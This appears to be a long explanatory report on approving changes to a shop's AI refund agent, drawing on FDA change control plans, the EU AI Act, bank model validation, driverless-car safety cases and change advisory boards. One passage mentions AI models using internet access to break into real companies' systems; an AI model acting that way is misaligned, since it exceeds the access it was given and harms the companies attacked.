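Rolling forward means repairing the fault in a new release instead of returning to an old one. It is often safer for data, because people keep working after the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit four test files, added a later change to another paragraph of each, and then restored the original files. This erased the later change every time. Merging the versions instead removed the agent's edit and kept the later change in all four files. When both changes affected the same line, the merge stopped and left the conflict for a person to resolve.

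The same danger applies to the shop's order database. Restoring Monday's copy would remove two days of orders, along with the records of refunds that customers received. The shop should leave the database in place and correct the affected entries one by one.

For the agent itself, returning to release 14 is usually better than rushing out an untested repair, because the shop knows how release 14 behaves. Rolling forward to a repaired version is safer when release 14's model is no longer available, when its tools cannot read the current data, or when going back would reopen a security hole that release 15 closed.

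The shop can prepare for this before launch by testing the new model with the old prompt when it checks how its changes interact. If that combination does well, the shop can switch to it instead of writing a repair on Wednesday morning. paddo likewise recommends having a tested way to fix forward.

A switch that disables the refund tool would give the shop time to choose. Developers have to build it beforehand, because adding one during an incident requires another release. With the tool off, the agent could still look up orders and answer questions while staff handled the refunds. Handling refunds this way is too much work for the shop to leave the tool off for long.

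## Can future changes be approved in advance?

The shop will have to replace its model repeatedly, because providers keep retiring old ones. A full approval each time would repeat much of the same work. Makers of medical devices face a stricter form of this problem, since a significant change to a device usually requires a new application to the regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. The plan describes certain future changes and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again.

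Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. It updates the December 2024 version, which had the same title. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), describes the same three-part plan and six worked examples in the newer text. The guidance is only advice, but manufacturers have to follow a plan once FDA has authorised it. If they don't, FDA can seize the device or seek a court order against its sale.

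### What a plan contains

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the performance the manufacturer expects. It also states how often updates will come, whether people or software will apply them, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital its own. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

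The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and deploy each change. It covers four subjects:

1. Data: where the training and test data come from, and how the manufacturer keeps them apart.
2. Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what prompts a change.
3. Performance: the study design, the measures and the results that count as a pass, all fixed in advance.
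4. Updates: how the new version reaches users, how the manufacturer tells them and monitors the device, and when it would roll back.

A table links each planned change to its tests. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of device regulators, adds that a plan should include a way to stop any change that fails its tests from going live.

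The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. In the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), staff explained that the assessment should compare each modified version with the device as it was before any of the changes, which prevents a slow decline. If each update were allowed to detect one percentage point fewer cases than the one before it, five updates could leave the device five points worse.

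### Which changes qualify

FDA names three kinds of change that may suit a plan. A manufacturer may improve measured performance by retraining on new data. It may extend the device to new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner. It may also adapt the device to a particular group of patients within the population it already serves. All changes must keep the device within its intended use.

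Before releasing an update, the manufacturer checks that the plan lists the change and that it has followed the protocol exactly. If both are true, it records the change and releases the update. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, and the manufacturer usually needs a new application. In one of FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists the retraining, but the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it must apply again. Changing the plan itself also usually requires a new application.

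FDA recommends that the device's labelling mention the plan. After each update, the labelling should describe what changed, how the device now performs, what data the manufacturer used and how users will learn of updates, for example through a version history.

### A worked example: the patient monitor

In another FDA example, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

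FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is three percentage points. The manufacturer must then show that the new sensitivity is above 87%. If the retrained model detects 910 of 1,000 unstable patients, the 95% confidence interval starts at about 89%, and the model passes. With 91 of 100, the interval starts at about 84%, and the model fails. The model must also show a statistically significant fall in false alarms. If it meets both conditions, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and releases the model.

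In a second scenario, the manufacturer finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. Sensitivity and false alarms are no worse than before. But the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to apply again before it can advertise the new ability.

### How manufacturers use plans

Few AI devices have a plan. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%), according to Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, at 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were right, 2023 and 2025 together would account for only 15 of Dabek's 43 plans, even though plans were becoming better known. The two studies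 probably counted devices or plans differently.

Dabek's team also found a list of changes in 90% of the plans, a protocol in 83%, arrangements for notifying users in 74% and an impact assessment in 72%. The team worked from FDA databases, so some of the missing parts may be missing only from the public record. Among plans with notification arrangements, 70% used labelling or instructions, 33% used messages in the software's interface, 30% contacted users directly and 18% used release notes.

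The researchers call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not yet been identified. One likely barrier is that manufacturers have to know years ahead what they will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a study of European law, makes this point about the most innovative devices, whose changes are the hardest to foresee.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, was updated under a plan approved in advance. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also had to show that the update was not meaningfully worse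 than the previous version for particular groups of patients. These checks are possible because Fibresolve has one narrow task with a correct answer.

### FDA's position on generative AI

A generative device, such as a chatbot that advises patients, accepts open-ended questions and writes its own answers. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reported in June that FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices but apparently no generative ones. In March, FDA had given one patient-facing application from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. MedTech Dive later reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

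IntuitionLabs, a vendor, disagrees and describes UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025, as the first such device in which patients interact with a language model. The congressional researchers are the more reliable source, but they worded their finding cautiously, so they may have missed a clearance or defined generative devices more narrowly.

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, so the existing rules still apply to generative devices. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments. Reuter (2026) was still reporting on them on 3 November in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* FDA has yet to decide how to adapt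 the existing rules.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA's paper distinguishes changes that the manufacturer makes from updates by the outside company that supplies the model. FDA might require only internal records for some changes and its own authorisation for others. It names predetermined change control plans as one way to handle changes that a manufacturer can anticipate. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

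Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that the government already lets medical AI reach patients before manufacturers have proved it safe. This is a single secondary report. Even if it is correct, it concerns how a device first reaches patients, and manufacturers would still need rules for changing the device later.

### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

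The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, and many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

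Article 43 explicitly exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after sale. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Replacing a rented model is not continued learning, so a provider who planned such a replacement would have to rely on the general definition of substantial modification. Relying on that definition is reasonable but less secure than using the explicit exemption.

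FDA reviews the plan before authorising the device. But under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products assess themselves, so no outsider has to examine the planned changes beforehand. An organisation that buys such a system should ask to see the planned changes.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, the duties for most high-risk systems start on 2 August 2026, and those for systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Whether the duties for the first group already apply depends on that amendment, so a provider should check the Act's current text before relying on either set of dates.

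European device law has its own test for significant changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of a new assessment often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. The proposed reform would introduce predetermined change control plans in Europe too.

The shop's refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so it could borrow these ideas without having to follow the rules.

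### Fixed models in drug manufacturing

Proposed European rules for making medicines are more restrictive. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, which adds AI to its guide to good manufacturing practice. It covers critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft requires models in these uses to be static, so that they do not learn while in service, and deterministic, so that identical inputs always give identical outputs. It explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses. Factories may use them elsewhere if trained staff remain responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

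The draft does not forbid replacing a model, but the factory has to assess each change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, decide whether to retest, and justify any decision not to. Comments on the draft closed on 7 October 2025. It will not bind manufacturers until the Commission adopts a final version, which may differ.

A deterministic model gives repeatable test results, so an inspector can reproduce them, but it can still be wrong about an input that nobody tested. If the shop's agent always refunded the chair when a customer wrote "the seat by the lamp is fine, the other thing isn't", it would be consistently wrong. The draft's requirement suits a model that inspects tablets under fixed lighting much better than one that reads customers' messages. Most of the uncertainty in the second kind of model comes from its inputs, and the draft addresses this by excluding language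 models from critical work.

### A plan for the shop

Suppose the shop writes its own plan after release 14. Its managers play FDA's role and approve three kinds of change for the next 12 months.

| Permitted change | Required tests | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A newer pinned model from the same provider, with any settings that it forces | 1,500 different simulated cases with at most 19 wrong refunds; 60 payment timeouts with no request for a second refund; 200 shadow cases that a person reads in full; a 16-day canary at 5% | Twice a year; nothing else changes in the same release |
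| New wording for one line of the prompt, with the same meaning | The same simulated cases and timeouts; a two-day canary at 5% | One line per release |
| A lower refund limit | The tool rejects a refund one cent above the new limit | Downwards only |

Any other change needs full approval, including a new tool, a higher refund limit, a different provider or new rules for long-term memory. The $100 cap and the limit of one refund per item stay in force throughout, and emails can still go only to the address on the order. The plan lapses if the shop has to stop a canary, because that means the earlier tests missed something. The shop records each release in a manifest and tells the staff who take over difficult cases what has changed.

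The limit of 19 is based on release 14's 1% rate of wrong refunds. With 19 mistakes in 1,500 cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is just under 2%. A model as good as release 14's has about an 88% chance of passing, and one that makes twice as many mistakes has about a 2% chance. As with FDA's patient monitor, every later version has to meet a standard based on the original. The shop can still apply this standard after 22 January because it doesn't need to run release 14 again.

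Without a limit on attempts, though, a team could keep testing versions until one passed. If it tested ten different versions that were all twice as bad as release 14, there would be an 18% chance that at least one would pass. The plan should therefore allow only three attempts, which reduces the chance to about 6%, and then require full approval.

Release 15 does not qualify under the plan because its line about settling a case in one reply is a new instruction, and the plan permits only rewording. The new model and its temperature setting would be acceptable alone, so the shop could release them under the plan and send the new line for full approval.

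### Can a plan cover a model that does not exist yet?

The first row of the shop's plan approves a model that nobody at the shop has seen. The best precedent in FDA's guidance is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions. The manufacturer tested it with one camera, but its plan allows other smartphones and tablets if their cameras meet a minimum specification and the software performs as well with them. Some of those phones may not yet be on sale when FDA authorises the plan. The shop could likewise treat the model as a part that anyone may replace if the finished agent passes its tests. Covington (2026), another law firm, reports that FDA expects a device's manufacturer to evaluate the finished device rather than the general-purpose model inside it.

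Advance approval would also save the shop time. The provider gives 60 days' notice, and a 16-day canary and 30 days for complaints leave 14 for everything else. If the managers have already agreed on the tests and pass marks, they don't have to negotiate them in those two weeks, when they might relax them because the old model is about to disappear.

The comparison with cameras has a weakness. Engineers know which camera properties matter to the software, such as resolution, and can set a minimum for each, but nobody has a comparable list for a language model. Nubank's agent, for example, stopped looking up customers' data when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1, and a specification written for the older model could easily have omitted that step.

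A general-purpose replacement model will also have abilities that the plan does not mention. The maker of the patient monitor had to apply again before it could advertise a new ability, but it could have left that ability out of the product's claims. A shop has less control because customers can use any ability the agent has. If the new model gives advice on electrical repairs more readily, somebody with a broken lamp will ask for it, and tests of refunds will not show whether the advice is safe.

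The buyer of a model can't complete FDA's protocol as written either. It doesn't know what data the provider used for training or what will lead the provider to retrain. It also can't easily prove that the test cases were absent from the training data. The shop's own scenarios are less likely to be in that data than a public benchmark, as long as its contract bars the provider from training on them.

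FDA is considering a partial remedy that would let the model's developer file confidential information about the model for device makers to cite in their applications. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the filing would not authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

These objections show that no one can describe a future model well enough to predict its behaviour. They do not rule out approving the conditions for using it, if the damage from an unforeseen fault is small and somebody looks for faults that the tests don't cover. In the shop's plan, a person looks for such faults by reading 200 shadow cases without a checklist, and can send the release for full approval on noticing anything new. If a new behaviour appears in 2% of cases, the sample has a 98% chance of containing at least one example,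 though the reader still has to recognise it. At three minutes per case, the reading takes ten hours.

If the provider updates the model without changing its name, the update doesn't fit the plan because it reaches customers before anyone can test it. The shop can only decide in advance how to respond. If its nightly check confirms that the model has changed, the shop could require staff approval for each refund until the agent passes the simulated cases again.

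Approving a replacement model in advance is reasonable for the shop, because the $100 refund cap holds whichever model is running and the canary exposes few customers to it. A chatbot that tells patients whether to seek emergency care has no equivalent safeguard, since the advice itself can cause harm and no simple rule in code can recognise bad advice. Its maker could prepare the tests in advance, but a regulator should see each new model's results before patients rely on it.

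## What do independent validation and safety cases add?

At the shop, the people who want release 15 to go live also write its scenarios, choose its measures and read its results. No outsider has the power to refuse the release, whereas a regulator can check a new medical chatbot and refuse it before patients rely on it. Banks address this problem by having people outside the development team examine a model. Makers of driverless cars must also combine many kinds of evidence into one decision, which they do in a document called a safety case.

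### How banks validate models

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. Three US regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. It describes how a bank should check these models and divides validation into three parts.

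The first is conceptual soundness, or whether the model is well designed. A validator examines the developers' assumptions, their choice of data and the tests they ran. If the developers built the model using data on loans made when unemployment was low, the validator would ask how it will perform in a recession.

The second part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Suppose the model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 260 do. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be about 14, so a gap of 60 would be very unlikely by chance. But defaults aren't fully independent, because one factory closure can cause many borrowers to default at once. The validator therefore has to find out whether the model is wrong or the economy has changed.

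Ongoing monitoring, the third part, repeats such checks as products, customers and markets change. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent business need may start earlier, but it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A canary release at 5% of traffic is a similar compromise.

All of this depends on what bank regulators call effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get the model changed. In the letter that introduced the previous guidance, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve said effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence. The testers who thought OpenAI's GPT-4o update felt slightly off were competent but had too little influence to stop it. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch date may have competence and influence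 but the wrong incentives.

Independence also affects how many faults a second review catches. Suppose the shop's developers find 80% of the serious faults in a release. If a second reviewer finds 80% of the rest, 4% of the original faults remain. But a reviewer who reruns the developers' scenarios with their oracle might find only 20% of what they missed, which leaves 16%. The second reviewer should therefore write new scenarios before seeing the old ones.

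The shop doesn't need a validation department for this. The Federal Reserve and its partners judge a validation process by the rigour of the review, not by how the bank is organised. Someone from the shop's accounts team who had no part in writing the prompt could spend two days trying to make release 15 pay wrong refunds. This would count as effective challenge only if that person could also hold the release.

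### Agents fall outside the revised guidance

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide on suitable controls for these systems through their ordinary risk management. Even without the footnote, the guidance would have fitted agents badly, because it defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and the shop's agent makes payments and sends emails.

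American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, argues that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about agents for themselves. That criticism is fair, but the old guidance, written in 2011 for models that make estimates, offered limited help with agents too. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the new guidance, said the regulators planned to issue a public request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

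US regulators began asking banks about their AI controls without waiting for new guidance. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing AI in every routine examination. Examiners asked banks what limits they had placed on models, how people reviewed the results, whether a kill switch existed and who could step in during a failure. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that US regulators were also asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

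Validation is harder when a company rents its model. Under SR 26-2, regulators expect a bank to understand a vendor's model, including its design and development data, but accept that the vendor may withhold code, data and methods. The buyer of a large language model lacks most of this information, so it can do little to assess the model's conceptual soundness, though it can still check the agent's actions and keep monitoring them. The guidance suggests benchmarking against other models where theory is of little use, and the shop does something similar when it compares release 15 with release 14.

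### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, including agents. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for what the government previously called artificial intelligence. *Super Intelligence* (2026), the bulletin announcing the framework, covers ordinary business uses, so the name doesn't mean that a bank's software outperforms people.

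The OCC tells examiners that a bank may grade an AI system by the possible consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. SR 26-2 doesn't count simple rules-based software as a model, so a bank that checked only its "models" could overlook the riskier system.

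By this standard, raising the shop's refund limit from $100 to $1,000 is a bigger change than it looks, even though a developer only has to edit one number. Swapping the model doesn't change the agent's powers. But the model's sophistication still matters, because a more capable model may find uses for its tools that nobody foresaw. Claude models used internet access to break into real companies' systems, and a less capable model might have done no damage with the same access.

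The framework has 16 components. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the ones closest to the shop's problem:

| Component | What a bank may do |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Record what the agent may and may not do, which data and systems it can use, and when a person must review or suspend it |
| Risk classification | Assess each use before deployment and after material changes, including whether its actions can be reversed |
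| Validation | Apply some principles of model risk management, adjusted for varying outputs and for models that a vendor keeps updating |
| Human control | Have a person approve each action, or have a person watch the agent with a practical ability to intervene |
| Monitoring | Track average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm |
| Testing | Match the range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests to what is at stake |

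The line on monitoring is the most useful to the shop. The agent could start sending one customer's address to another customer once a week while its average rate of wrong refunds stayed at 1%, so the shop needs a separate alarm for that event.

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which creates no enforceable standards. Morrison Foerster notes that it still shows what examiners may consider, which gives banks a practical reason to read it. The framework is more useful as a list of questions than as evidence, because the OCC does not report whether banks that work this way have fewer failures.

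### Why test miles cannot prove a car safe

A driverless car must avoid accidents that are very rare per mile but fatal when they happen. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as people. If *R* is the probability of driving a mile without a failure and *C* is the confidence required, the number of failure-free miles needed is

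*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

This is the exact form of the rule of three. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher, *n* must be about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the best case. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much easier to measure because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula requires about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

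A contributor to a System Safety mailing list asks, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years and 275 million miles about five months. The arithmetic is right, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads amounts to a full release, so the public would carry the risk that the test was supposed to measure. Each software update during the test would also make the earlier miles weaker evidence.

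Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work at the driverless taxi company Waymo, have since compared its crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver to human crash rates in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. This is strong evidence about injuries, but the distance is only about a fifth of the 275 million miles needed for evidence about deaths. The data also came after Waymo had decided to carry passengers, so the company needed some other basis for that decision.

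### How a safety case works

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need methods besides road testing. GlobalSpec lists the suggested methods as accelerated testing, simulators, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies. None of these is enough alone, so somebody has to explain how they fit together.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a driverless taxi, the main claim might be that it can carry passengers in one city, below 45 miles an hour and never in snow, with fewer serious injuries than human drivers cause. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. One might be that the brakes still work if one computer fails, and another that the car avoids pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. The developer also records assumptions, such as the map being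 up to date, so that staff can check them later.

The claim about pedestrians shows how road data, simulation and argument combine. Suppose road recordings show that a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in every 100,000 miles. The developer simulates 10,000 such events, varying the speed, distance and light, and the car hits the pedestrian in two. Multiplying the rates gives one collision in 500 million miles, which is too rare for any affordable road test to measure directly. This estimate depends on the simulated pedestrians behaving like real ones. If the car would actually hit the pedestrian in 20 of 10,000 events, the true rate is one collision in 50 million miles. The developer can test the assumption with dummies on a closed track, and by comparing simulated near misses with those on the road. The calculation does not cover situations that nobody thought to simulate.

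UL 4600, a standard that the safety organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. It contains long lists of hazards and mistakes that developers have to consider, and it requires an independent assessor to check the case, but it doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a pass mark. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim in the case still holds. If the case assumes that the car detects pedestrians at 50 metres, and the logs show that it detects them later than that too often, that part of the case has failed even if nobody has been hurt. The standard leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable, so meeting it shows that the developer made a thorough argument but doesn't show that the car is safe.

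Waymo published its own method in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb and colleagues, 2020). The company gathers evidence about three layers: the vehicle's hardware, its driving behaviour, and operations such as maintenance and help for passengers. The evidence includes hazard analysis, closed-track tests, simulation and driving on public roads. Senior staff weigh the results together before a release rather than relying on a single number.

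In a later Waymo comparison, Scanlon and colleagues (2022) reconstructed real fatal crashes in simulation and tested how Waymo's software and a model of an ideal human would respond to another driver's mistake. The ideal human is sober and always watching the road, which makes it a demanding benchmark because most real drivers are sometimes distracted. The software avoided 75% of the crashes and the ideal human 62.5%. But Waymo built both the simulation and the model of the human, which is a good reason to want an outside assessor.

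Aircraft regulators ask for specific evidence as well as an argument. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They can't trace a requirement to particular numbers inside a neural network, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper asks developers to document and check the training data, the learning process and the finished model. The paper covers only models that stop learning before they enter service and that assist or work alongside people. The agency published a first set of proposed rules in November 2025. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also separates fixed models from ones that keep learning, and proposes starting with low-risk uses. Another accepted technique, similar in purpose to the shop's refund cap, is to pair a complex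 component with a simple, verified monitor that hands control to a safe backup if the component leaves its limits.

### Looking for reasons to approve

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe and therefore look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case that BAE Systems completed in 2005 for the Nimrod, a British military patrol plane it manufactured. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

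Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the British government and found, in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), that the safety case had missed a serious and long-standing fire risk. Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, so most people involved assumed the plane was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, so a careful reader could have seen that the argument was unfinished.

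Defenders of safety cases reply that an independent reviewer should look for such gaps. On the Nimrod project, the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that it had signed off the work without reading the manufacturer's reports. Independent review can still help, but an organisation needs evidence that the reviewer challenged the work, such as a list of the faults found and the changes that followed. If a reviewer has approved ten releases without requesting a change, the releases may have been excellent or the review may have been weak.

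A second reply is to include counter-evidence in the safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) asks safety-case authors to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to answer each one or openly accept the remaining doubt. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson goes further and argues that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. Both ideas make it harder to write a case that contains only favourable evidence. An author can still choose defeaters that are easy to answer, so someone else should supply at least some of the defeaters.

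Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter and easier to understand. Few of the people responsible for the plane had studied the large volume of documents they had. A company with one refund agent can probably fit its safety case on a page.

### A one-page case for release 15

Suppose the canary has ended and the shop wants to give release 15 to everyone. The shop's main claim is that the agent can handle all customer cases for the next six months because its mistakes will be rare, small and correctable. The accounts reviewer fills in the last column.

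| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No refund exceeds $100, and no item gets two refunds | A reviewer read the refund tool's code, and the tool rejected payments that broke each limit | The agent has no other way to pay | None found |
| 2. Fewer than 2% of cases end in a wrong refund | 16 wrong refunds in 1,600 canary cases, with a 95% interval up to 1.6% | Later cases resemble December's | Five of the 16 mistakes involved gift cards |
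| 3. Fewer than one case in 1,000 includes an email that endangers or seriously misleads a customer | A person read 200 shadow cases and found no such email | The reader would recognise one | In a trial, the agent explained how to rewire a broken lamp |
| 4. The shop can stop the agent and correct its mistakes | Staff rehearsed a rollback and a corrective payment | A tested replacement for release 14 exists after 22 January | Nobody can withdraw an email that a customer has read |

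Claim 3 has the weakest support. By the rule of three, 200 clean cases show only that the rate of bad emails is below 1.5%, or 30 cases a day, while the claim allows two a day. The reviewer has also found an example of what the claim says is rare. The refund limits in claim 1 contain the damage if claim 2 is false, but nothing in the code contains the damage from bad advice about electricity.

Separate test reports could easily hide this gap, because each would show a pass. Setting the claims beside their evidence also shows where more work would help most. The shop would need about 3,000 clean cases to support claim 3, which would take 150 hours to check at three minutes each. The people already reading the 1,600 canary cases to check the refunds could check the emails at the same time. If all 1,600 were clean, the upper limit would fall to about 0.2%, or four cases a day.

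The shop could also make the claim easier to support by changing the agent to send refund confirmations from a fixed template and pass any question about repairs or injuries to staff. Developers can verify the template by reading it. Recognising those questions still depends on a model or a list of words, so it would need testing.

Doubts about individual claims add up. If the approver is 95% sure of each of the four claims, the chance that all of them are true could be as low as 80%. A safety case with 40 claims, each at 95%, might give no useful assurance. This is another reason to keep the case short and to base it as much as possible on limits that somebody can verify.

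### Which practices need a fixed task?

Effective challenge carries over to agents almost unchanged, because a sceptical reviewer with authority can question any kind of system. Grading by consequence does too, because an agent's list of tools and limits is often easier to assess than its model, and approvers can use it to judge how much harm one mistake can do.

Outcomes analysis carries over less well to agents. A bank can observe whether a borrower repays or defaults, but when the shop's agent refuses a refund, someone has to read the case and judge whether the refusal was right. The shop's outcomes analysis can therefore be only as accurate as its reviewers' judgments.

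Driverless cars can also be compared with human drivers, because governments count human drivers' crashes. The shop has probably never counted its staff's mistakes, but it could do so by mixing some cases handled by people, unlabelled, into the ones its reviewers check. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong is an improvement if staff get 3% wrong, but if staff get only 0.3% wrong, the shop has to justify using an agent that makes more than three times as many mistakes.

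The boundary around the task is the hardest part to transfer to agents. A taxi company can restrict its cars to mapped streets and good weather, and a car can check its position against the map. But people can ask a refund agent about anything, and recognising that a conversation has gone off topic takes the same kind of judgement that the shop is trying to test. An agent's safety case therefore becomes more convincing as its owner narrows what the agent can do. A safety case for a general assistant with access to a company's email, files and bank account would have to cover so many kinds of harm that nobody could be confident of having listed them all.

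Even a good safety case goes out of date, some parts sooner than others. When the shop prepares release 16 with another new model, claim 1 will still hold if the refund tool and the agent's permissions are the same. Claims 2 and 3 will need new evidence, because the old evidence came from a different model. Claim 4 will need another rehearsal, this time of a return to release 15.

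## Who should approve a change, and what are they approving?

Somebody has to accept a safety case. In many companies, a change advisory board makes the final decision. This is a committee from several departments that meets regularly, often weekly, to approve changes to live software. Researchers have surveyed thousands of software professionals about such boards, and the results are mostly unfavourable.

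### Do approval boards prevent failures?

The best-known evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google Cloud. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, found that organisations that needed outside approval for changes released less often and took longer to get a change live and to recover from failures. It found no correlation between outside approval and the share of changes that failed. Yates, in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, quotes the book's conclusion that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". The book draws on more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organisations, according to its publisher, IT Revolution (2022).

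DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) examined change approval again, with almost 1,000 new respondents. Respondents whose organisation required a board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group, while those who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the highest. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

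The 2.6 figure is less informative than it looks, because DORA defines its groups partly by speed. Teams in the lowest group typically release between once a month and once every six months. A board that meets monthly can put a team in that group without making the team's software worse.

The finding on failed changes matters more to an approver, but it is also weak. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, an earlier survey of 9,200 people that Forsgren, Humble and Kim also worked on, found that outside approval had a negligible effect on failed changes. But no specific practice, not even automated testing, correlated strongly with failed changes. Since the survey did not detect the benefit of testing, it could easily have missed the benefit of an approval board.

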